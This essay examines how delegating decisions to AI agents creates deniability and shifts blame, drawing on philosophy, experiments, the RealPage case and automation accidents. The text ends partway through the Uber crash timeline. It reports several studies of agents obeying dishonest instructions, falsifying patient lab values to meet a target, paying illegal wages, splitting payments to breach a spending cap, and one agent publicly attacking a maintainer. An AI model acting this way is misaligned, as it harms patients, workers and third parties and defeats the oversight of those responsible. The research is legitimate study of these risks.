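# How the design of AI delegation creates deniability and shifts blame

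## What it takes to blame someone, and how a system can get in the way

Delegation means giving a person or an AI system a task and the authority to carry it out. Companies and public bodies have always delegated to employees and contractors. They now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools and accounts as well as producing text. An agent can answer customers or decide insurance claims. The person or organization that delegates and benefits from the result is the principal. Often two firms are responsible for different parts of this arrangement. The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it in its own operations.

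When a delegated decision harms somebody, the way it was delegated can make it hard to say who should be held responsible. The managers may not have known what the system was doing, the employee who signed may have been unable to change anything, and the developer may never have seen the case. Each of them then has deniability, meaning they can deny knowing about a wrong, or being responsible for it, and others cannot easily disprove the denial. Engineered deniability is deniability that results from how a system or organization is arranged. It can arise without anyone planning it, through ordinary choices about staffing, contracts and record-keeping.

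### The conditions for blame

Most philosophical accounts of blame include at least three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out. The person must have had some control over the outcome, must have been able to know the possible consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise. In practice, being free to act otherwise usually means having a reasonable alternative. Many philosophers treat this condition as part of control and count two conditions.

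Delegation disturbs the knowledge condition for blame more than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To blame John directly, we would ordinarily require that he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. Philosophers also disagree about whether he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, or only that someone might get hurt. A manager who sets a target for a machine almost never foresees a particular victim, but can often foresee that there will be victims.

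Ignorance excuses John only if he is not to blame for being ignorant. Perhaps he threw away the operating booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission by which a person brings about his own later ignorance. Some philosophers reply that John is blameworthy for discarding the booklet only if he knew, at that moment, that doing so was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not, the search for a blameworthy act moves back another step, and a good deal of everyday blame for carelessness starts to look unfounded. One objection to the strictest form of this view is that a person could escape blame simply by not thinking about whether an action is wrong. That is a serious cost, and a larger one for organizations, which can make not-thinking a matter of routine. (Willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one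 suspects, has a legal doctrine of its own.)

### Culpability, liability and accountability

An arrangement can remove one of these three and leave the others in place. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame: a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and the action was faulty.

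Liability is a legal obligation to pay or be punished, and it does not always require culpability. Under strict liability, a defendant must compensate the victim even if nobody has shown fault. Conversely, a firm can deserve blame for a harm that no court recognizes or that its terms of service disclaim.

Writers on algorithms often use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum", such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and "the actor may face consequences". Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences, formal or informal, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Similarly, he did not count transparency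 as accountability, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to examine it. An insurer that posts its denial rate on a website is being transparent, and it becomes accountable when some body can question the figure and act on the answer.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who later co-wrote the paper by Cooper and colleagues, warned that computerization was eroding accountability. She described four barriers to it, each of which interferes with a different part of judging that someone is to blame.

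When many people contribute to a computer system, it is hard to tell who caused an accident, a difficulty known as the problem of "many hands." The person closest to the accident is often not the one who made the important decision. The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the two researchers who analyzed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Machine learning involves even more people, because a company may build on a model that another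 company trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

Calling software errors "bugs" obscures fault, because if programmers and customers regard errors as a natural hazard, no particular error looks like anybody's failure. Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues argue that statistical systems have since made this excuse more plausible. Their example is a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumor, the developer can call the miss a bug. If someone objects that the detector is working to specification, the developer can answer that they always expected it to get 6% of cases wrong. Neither answer addresses the decision, made by a person, that 94% was good enough for patients.

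Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer for the harm. Nissenbaum compares a computer to a bullet, which can cause harm without intending anything. People can also blame mathematics. When journalists reported racial bias in a risk-assessment tool made by the company Northpointe, the company replied that different measures of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one on which its tool showed no bias. The measures are indeed incompatible, but the company still chose which one to use.

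The last barrier is ownership without liability, which lets a firm be to blame for something without having to answer for it. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products but use their licenses to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some vendors also cite trade secrecy when they refuse outside auditors, so the property right they profit from also keeps others from getting evidence of fault.

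Cooper and colleagues think better standards, audits and law can weaken all four obstacles. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) object that reform cannot remove some conditions. An AI system cannot serve a sentence or feel remorse, so a setup in which the AI is the only candidate for blame makes accountability impossible "regardless of effort". By their own definition, however, the impossibility lasts only as long as the setup does, and people can change who operates the system, under what name and with what authority. Their argument works better as a warning to examine the setup before trying to improve the software.

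### An insurer, a nurse and a vendor

Suppose a health insurer's executives give an AI agent the goal of cutting payouts by 8%. The agent reads claims and proposes denials, which a nurse on the insurer's staff approves. An outside vendor supplies the agent's model. Nobody measures how many denials are wrong, and over the year some patients with valid claims go without treatment. None of these choices is unusual, and a company could make each of them for respectable reasons.

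The 8% goal makes it harder to show that the executives meet the knowledge condition. They set the amount and let the agent decide how to reach it, so they can truthfully say that they never ordered the denial of a valid claim. On the strict view of foresight, this may excuse them because they had no belief about any particular patient. On the looser view, it helps them only if they had reason to think that fraud and error made up about 8% of payouts. Otherwise, they could expect some of the savings to come from valid claims.

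The nurse's approval weakens the executives' causal connection to the harm, because their goal now affects the patient only after a qualified professional signs off. She is less to blame than she appears. She formally has control, knowledge and the power to refuse, but she may have only two minutes for each file, the agent's summary instead of the medical record, and a supervisor who queries every refusal. Approval by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to change the decision is nominal review, and it leaves the nurse without real control or a reasonable alternative.

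When the insurer buys the model from a vendor, knowledge and control are divided between the two firms. The vendor's engineers know how the model tends to fail, but they did not set the goal and do not see the patients. The insurer's staff know the goal but cannot inspect the model. Each firm can then say that whatever it did not know or control was the other's responsibility.

Leaving wrongful denials unmeasured leaves everyone involved knowing less. The executives see savings and no errors, the nurse never learns which of her approvals were mistakes, and the vendor hears of no failures to fix. The missing count also weakens accountability, because a regulator who arrives two years later has very little to ask about. Of the four choices, this one most resembles a benighting act, and it would have been easy to avoid by having a second doctor re-examine a hundred denials a month.

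The insurer still controls the arrangement as a whole. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the consultant Alexandra Frye argues that a deployer typically decides the goals, guardrails, monitoring and escalation paths, and that the common failures of AI are so well known that ignorance of them is no defense. She therefore doubts that business uses of AI produce responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which blame seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it. Her argument is strong when applied to the insurer as a company, but weaker when applied to the individuals inside it. The executive who set the goal may have had no say in the nurse's caseload, and the manager who decided the caseload may never have seen the goal.

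### Where the blame goes

A patient who complains may find that no one takes the blame. The insurer regrets the error, everybody involved has an excuse, and the patient bears the loss as if it were bad luck.

A subordinate may take the blame instead. The nurse signed the denial, so the insurer disciplines her and announces better training. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The person need not be an employee. Cooper and colleagues cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as cases of blame shifting to the user.

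Blaming the machine has the same practical result as blaming no one, since the machine cannot compensate anyone or be held to account. But it gives the public an explanation, so people may stop looking for another. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent had a human-seeming identity, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

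Finally, another firm may take the blame. The insurer blames the vendor's model, and the vendor blames the insurer's goal. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company accused of disadvantaging minority applicants, argued that it only made recommendations and wasn't responsible for the final decision. It later paid a substantial settlement, according to the Blog of the APA. This outcome is often better for the victim than the others because a company with money is visibly involved, though the victim may first have to work out which company did what.

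### Deliberate and accidental deniability

"Plausible deniability" began as an explicit design requirement. On June 18, 1948, the US National Security Council issued directive NSC 10/2, which put the CIA in charge of covert operations. The directive required the operations to be planned so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them", as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*. The aim was to hide the country's role. In 1975, a U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church, investigating assassination plots, reported that officials had since stretched the doctrine to hide the decisions of Presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates withheld information from their superiors so that the superiors could deny knowledge, and both used euphemisms.

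The committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses, but the evidence on presidential approval was still inconclusive. The committee could not tell whether this was because the denial had worked or because the agencies had been able to act without approval, since both can leave the same record.

So the gap itself proves little about intent. The choices that produced it are better evidence. An email in which someone rejects an audit of denials because a court might one day read the results would be strong evidence, as would a decision to stop counting errors when the count began to rise. Tracking only some kinds of error is more ambiguous but still suggestive. If the insurer tracks wrongful payments to the dollar but doesn't track wrongful denials, it has shown that it can measure mistakes but measures only the ones that cost it money. A company that tracks neither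 is more likely to be careless.

In a middle case, nobody plans the gap, but somebody notices it and leaves it open because it is useful. The evidence for this is what managers did after a warning. Nobody has established how common it is. Nguyen and colleagues cite research arguing that organizations exploit unaccountability as a strategic resource. Their own study of 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals suggests that scholars make this charge more readily than practitioners do. They coded 27 passages in the papers, but only four in the interviews, about narratives that shield companies by presenting AI as inevitable or too complex to govern. These figures only count mentions, and practitioners may have reasons not to raise the subject.

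The U.S. Senate committee did not base responsibility on intent alone. It held that presidents had a duty to find out about their government's major activities, especially when they had reason to believe that something similar had happened before. It concluded that they "should have known about the plots", whether or not anyone had told them.

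## Vague goals that ask for wrongdoing without stating it

The executives in the insurance example could set their 8% goal without ordering anyone to deny a valid claim. A person who orders wrongdoing outright has to see themselves as dishonest, and anyone who reads the order later may see them that way too. If doing wrong is the easiest way for the agent to reach a goal, the principal can benefit without ever asking for it explicitly, and with less harm to their self-image and reputation.

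Managers also have good reasons to set goals without specifying the steps. A subordinate often knows the work better, and no list of rules covers every case, so a vague goal is poor evidence of a bad motive. Researchers who study real companies also struggle to tell whether vagueness leads people to ask for more wrongdoing or whether dishonest people prefer vague language. Experimenters can separate these explanations by randomly assigning who can set vague goals.

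### Moral wiggle room

The economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran an early version of this test in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). They used a dictator game, in which one of two participants decides how much money each receives. In the basic version, the decider could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or give them both $5. About 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, the decider still chose between $6 and $5, but the screen hid what the other person would get. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the other person with $1, as before, or with $5, in which case taking more money hurt nobody. Deciders could find out which by clicking a button for free, but about 44% did not. When the two people's interests conflicted, fewer than four in ten deciders chose the equal split.

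Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people act fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves, and care less about what the other person receives. They call the slack in a situation that lets someone act selfishly without having to see it that way "moral wiggle room". The groups were small, and some of the people who did not click may just have been inattentive. Still, nearly half the deciders did not make the one free click that would have removed the excuse.

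### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked whether machines give people the same kind of leeway. They ran 13 experiments in four main studies. The first two studies used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll, report it, and earn one cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

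The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it. The instructions took three forms.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Entered each result | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose, for each of the six faces, the number the program should report | about 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: always accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
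| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants who picked training data saw ten rolls but only five of the matching reports, to reflect that programmers rarely read a whole dataset. The choice was still fairly transparent. When the researchers asked a separate group to predict how each dataset would make the program behave, the most common answers were correct.

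In the second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty rates almost matched those in the first study. The vaguer interfaces did not attract more delegators, contrary to the researchers' expectations. People took advantage of a vague interface when they had one but showed no sign of seeking one out, although each participant saw only one interface and could not choose between them.

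Honesty fell by 20 percentage points even when participants had to write explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not predicted. Vagueness cannot explain this drop, because someone who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a two has stated the lie in full. Some people seem willing to lie simply because something else carries out the lie. Vagueness better explains the further drop of about 60 points when participants used the dial instead of writing rules.

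A weakness of the 15% figure is that only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of looking honest. But random choice can't explain the whole pattern. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated on the dial did so to the fullest extent, which is at least about twice as many as chance would put at the profit end. The middle positions are harder to interpret, because some participants may have wanted a moderate lie while others may only have wanted a compromise between two words that both sound good.

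A follow-up led by Neele Engelmann makes confusion a less likely explanation. Köbis describes it in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*. Explaining to participants how the system worked did not reduce misuse, although it should have if they had misunderstood the dial. Labeling the setting "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit" did reduce misuse, which suggests that participants knew what they were asking for and preferred not to see it named.

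### Instructions in ordinary language

People usually instruct AI agents in words, so the third study replaced the dial with a text box. Its 390 participants each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine, then stated what they had expected the agent to report. By that measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating. Independent human raters put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating where the writers admitted none. The writers may have been hiding what they meant, or the raters may have been too suspicious, and a court that had only the text would face the same uncertainty.

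The 25% figure is about the same as the figure for explicit rules and far below the figure for the dial. Vagueness alone does not easily explain this, because an English sentence can be as vague as any dial, and Köbis and colleagues list natural language among the interfaces that allow vague commands. One possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that people have to compose a written request but only have to select a setting on a dial. If so, a dashboard with a savings target already on it is a greater risk than an empty chat box.

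People also did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the die-roll task, the difference in requested cheating could easily have been due to chance. The fourth study used a tax game. In it, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions for reporting their income. A 35% tax on the reported income went to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%. The gap was statistically reliable but small, though a two-point difference in tax compliance across a whole country would be a lot of money.

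People may behave differently when they report to a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) summarizes earlier research by Cohn and colleagues, which found that people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine instead of a person. Together, these results suggest that the interface and the audience affect honesty more than whether the subordinate is human.

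### Whether the agent obeys

The larger difference between humans and machines was in how they carried out the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for matching what the principal wanted. When an instruction asked for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The difference remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions meant for humans and vice versa.

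Whether a delegate refuses affects deniability as well as the amount of cheating. A claims clerk who refuses to deny valid claims protects some patients and also tells the manager that the request was improper. After that, the manager can no longer plausibly claim not to have known. If an AI agent silently complies instead, the patients lose that protection, the manager gets no warning, and there is no clerk who could testify about the request. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

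The study then retested GPT-4 alongside GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79% of the fully dishonest requests and the other three with 98%. The researchers added warnings that ranged from a general reminder about integrity to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and placed them in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. All four models refused most of the time only when the ban came at the end of the request, where a user who wants to cheat has no reason to put it.

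A principal can also avoid giving instructions by choosing an agent that already behaves as the principal wants. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a similar result among humans from Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, whose participants tended to pick the agents who would give the least to others. An insurer does much the same when it buys whichever model saved other insurers the most money.

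Delegation does not always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that it encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss.

### Newer models under a target

The models in the study by Köbis and colleagues came out in 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the compliance rates of roughly 60% to 95% should not be quoted for current models. The rates also come from explicit requests to cheat, which a model can recognize and refuse, while a vague goal contains no such request.

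More recent tests come closer to the vague case, but they are not replications, because researchers wrote the goals and no human principal stood to gain. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 tasks. Each task gave the agent rules, a performance target, and a way to hit the target by breaking the rules. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file had a low enough lab result. Minimax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that the other 25 results might be data entry errors, and overwrote them with lower numbers.

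Each task came in two versions, one that demanded the outcome ("We must ensure that...") and one that only mentioned that a good result would be valuable. Across the 12 models, the violation rate averaged about 33% with the demand and 29% with the hint. Three models, including GPT-5.5, broke the rules slightly more often after the hint, but with about 40 runs per version, these differences may be noise. A principal who hints therefore gets nearly as many violations as one who demands the outcome, and can show an investigator a much more innocent-looking prompt.

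The choice of model made far more difference than the wording. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 committed violations in 63% of its runs. Li and colleagues designed the scenarios to be tempting, so these rates don't predict how often deployed agents break rules, but they suggest that a company could find out in advance which models will falsify records to reach a target.

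A profit goal alone may not lead AI agents to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents run coffee businesses, agents told only to maximize net income showed no misconduct. None messaged the rival they might have colluded with.

Targets that no lawful action can meet are more dangerous. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes a simulation in which a labor-cost target fell every ten periods until it reached 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage. In a matched version where the target did not fall, all eight stayed within the law. Violations began suddenly once the target dropped below the minimum wage.

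The goal in such a case is vague only in its wording. Anyone who compares the two numbers can see that the target requires an illegal wage, so whoever set it effectively asked for one. The insurer's 8% is harder to judge without knowing how much fraud and error there was to cut, but the executives could have found that out before choosing it.

Some violations seem to involve no decision to break a rule. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of AI agents handled customer complaints under a $40 quarterly cap on payments, and each agent could approve up to $20 on its own. The teams broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those they did so through several individually permitted payments. The agent that pushed spending over the cap could usually see the running total, but agents explicitly acknowledged the cap in only one of the 48 runs. Stronger pressure to perform raised the share of runs with this kind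 of breach from 70% to 87%. In such cases, the principal could sincerely deny intending the breach.

A goal can also affect the advice a principal receives. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested eight models on ambiguous safety documents, in some cases with instructions to pursue profit. Under those instructions, the models acknowledged the risks but reasoned their way to permissive conclusions. An executive who asked for such an analysis could later show a careful-looking memo that supported going ahead, without having asked anyone to play down the danger.

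### Whether the principal escapes punishment

The rest of the moral cost comes from other people's reactions. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested these reactions in groups of four in *Shifting the blame* (2012). One person could split points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for themselves and a second person and 1 each for the other two. They could also leave this choice to the second person. Afterwards, one of the two people who had no say could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

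The first person bore most of the punishment when they chose the unfair split themselves, but the delegate bore most of it when the first person delegated and the delegate chose that split. This happened even though the first person could have guaranteed a fair result and had good reason to expect that the delegate, who also gained from the unfair split, might choose it. Bartling and Fischbacher concluded that avoiding blame was a strong motive for delegating.

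The delegate in this game could choose freely, so punishing them made some sense. The nurse in the insurance example has much less freedom, so blaming her is closer to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Unlike a human delegate, a machine has no earnings that can be taken away as punishment. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, suggests that decision-makers avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If that holds outside the laboratory, no one receives some of the punishment that a human delegate would have received.

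*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* offers similar evidence. Participants treated a language model's decision about the same whether another person had chosen to delegate to it or the model had taken over at random. They also generally thought it appropriate to delegate openly. So they did not penalize the choice to use a model in itself, though the experiment measured ordinary prosocial behavior, not reactions to deliberate harm.

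People who punish others in these experiments see only the outcome and who chose it. A real investigator can also question the principal and read the emails that came before the decision, and might find that the principal knew exactly what the delegate would do. The experiments are therefore better evidence about first reactions, such as those of customers and the press, than about what happens after a long inquiry.

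### From the laboratory to a company

The die-roll results do not transfer directly to a company. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying. An executive's bonus is a much stronger temptation, but the executive could also lose their career and perhaps go to prison. We cannot tell from the experiments which would matter more.

Köbis and colleagues point out that behavior in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. This is good evidence that the task identifies people who cheat elsewhere, but weaker evidence that a goal dial would affect managers the same way it affects online participants, because the earlier studies did not test dials.

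A bigger problem is that only the die-roll studies compared the interfaces, and false reports in those studies cost nobody but the researchers. The tax game had a victim, since each undeclared dollar reduced a donation to the Red Cross, but its participants only wrote instructions in words. Nobody in these experiments set a dial that hurt an identifiable third party, so we can't assume that 85% of insurance executives would trade patients' treatment for profit.

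Participants also acted alone, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social component. In a company, a goal passes through several people before it reaches an agent. Any of them could object, but each could also assume that someone else had checked the goal, or tighten the target a little to be safe.

The experiments may understate how much deniability a company can get. A participant who moved the dial toward profit had no honest way to earn more, because the die had already been rolled. An insurer can cut payouts honestly by catching fraud or negotiating lower prices with hospitals, so its executives can set an aggressive goal and sincerely hope the agent will reach it honestly. That makes them less culpable than someone who wants the agent to lie, but an outsider can't tell the two apart. Rahwan makes the related point in the institute's interview that if a log shows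 a user told an AI to "maximize my profit", no one can tell from it whether the user meant this innocently or as a veiled request to cheat.

Companies tend to leave more evidence than a log entry. They forecast what a target will require, discuss vendors in meetings, and react when the results come in. The US government relied on this kind of evidence in a dispute over rents.

### RealPage

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Köbis and colleagues cite it as a real example of their concern, noting that its marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025.

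The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected confidential information from competing landlords, including signed leases and renewal offers, and used it to train its models and recommend rents to those landlords' rivals. It also alleges that rules built into the software, called "guardrails", overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents above competitive levels. Under the alleged arrangement, a landlord who wanted higher rents only had to sign its own license and follow the recommendations, without calling a competitor to agree on a price.

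So far the case resembles the goal dial, because a landlord could ask for more revenue without saying how competitors' prices would be used. But the department also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices. According to the department, they compared its effect to a rising tide that lifts all ships, and competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software. If the allegations are true, the landlords understood the method, and the software mainly spared them from making an explicit agreement with one another.

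Despite the vagueness, the department sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition. It argued that landlords made such an agreement by adopting software they knew would align their prices. Under this theory, the government can prove its case without finding an order to fix rents, but it needs evidence of what the landlords understood when they signed.

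No court has tested that theory in the settlements reached so far. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved the department's settlement with RealPage. The company admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Rico (2025) of the Associated Press, will pay no damages to the department. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in a separate class action. The defendants denied wrongdoing there too. On the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, Angeion Group told renters that the court "has not decided who is right or wrong". Köbis and colleagues therefore go further than these settlements support when they say the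 software "engaged in unlawful price fixing".

Landlords have been settling separately. In March 2026, a judge approved the US Department of Justice's agreement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. In June, another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million, as MLex reported in *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge followed in July. In September, the District of Columbia agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. When the judge approved the department's deal with RealPage itself, North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's own case was still active.

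With narrow exceptions, the department's settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and it lets RealPage train its models only on data that is at least 12 months old and not from active leases. RealPage also may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and its software may accept recommendations automatically only within limits that each landlord has set. This moves landlords some way from the dial toward explicit rules, because a landlord who sets a limit has made a specific choice that a regulator can ask them to explain.

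## How blame lands on the nearest human operator

In the insurance example, the nurse is the easiest person to blame because her name is on every denial. Pilots and control-room operators have been in the same position for decades. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, though, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

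Elish wrote that an operator may end up in this role "accidentally or intentionally". Her examples look accidental, since nobody seems to have designed a control room or a cockpit to have someone to blame. The existence of a moral crumple zone therefore doesn't prove that anyone wanted one. A moral crumple zone also differs from ordinary scapegoating, in which a manager picks someone to blame after the event, because the division of control determines beforehand who will be blamed. Anyone who replaced the operator would be in the same position.

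### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Workers clearing a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and the cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

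The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But they acted on false information from a control room that other people had designed, and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but hadn't shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

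Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Two pilots were also moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

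French investigators listed the plane's feedback to the crew, the pilots' training and the crew's response among the causes. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The pilots had more chance to prevent disaster than the operators at Three Mile Island, because a stall at that height is fairly simple to correct, but Elish argues that the system had left them badly prepared to correct it.

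After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, by contrast, the *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake in a headline. Elish suggests several reasons. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The machine had also plainly failed to work as its designers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely worked as designed. So operators seem most likely to be blamed soon after a well-publicized accident, when they could see that something was wrong and the machine worked as designed. However, Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often this happens.

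### From routine automation to a human at fault

The pattern usually begins with a sensible decision to automate routine work, which leaves a person to watch the machine and handle exceptions. That person keeps formal authority over all the work. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it, and courts have consistently upheld this, although software now does most of the flying.

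People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the research in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Operators grow more complacent as the automation improves. They also lose skills they no longer practice. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly.

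When the machine cannot handle a situation, control returns to the person, who is likely to face a hard case with little time left. Engineers call this the handoff problem. According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving car program after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this problem.

After an accident, the official account tends to show a working machine and a human in charge. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as functioning correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and autopilot interact, so if that interaction causes a crash, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be found to have failed.

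Marketing widens the gap between what people believe about the machine and what its operator must do. In 1986, a newspaper quoted an aviation expert who said the new Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe a similar problem with AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that a company that calls its system autonomous implies that it can run without sustained human oversight, even though largely unseen workers keep it reliable and are exposed to liability when it fails.

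A company could take all these steps in good faith. But psychologists have described the problem since at least 1983, so a company that now relies on a lone, bored supervisor has had plenty of warning.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

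| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing the classification, and discarded her past positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency, then held back braking for one second without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
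| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the driver steered | Began to steer |

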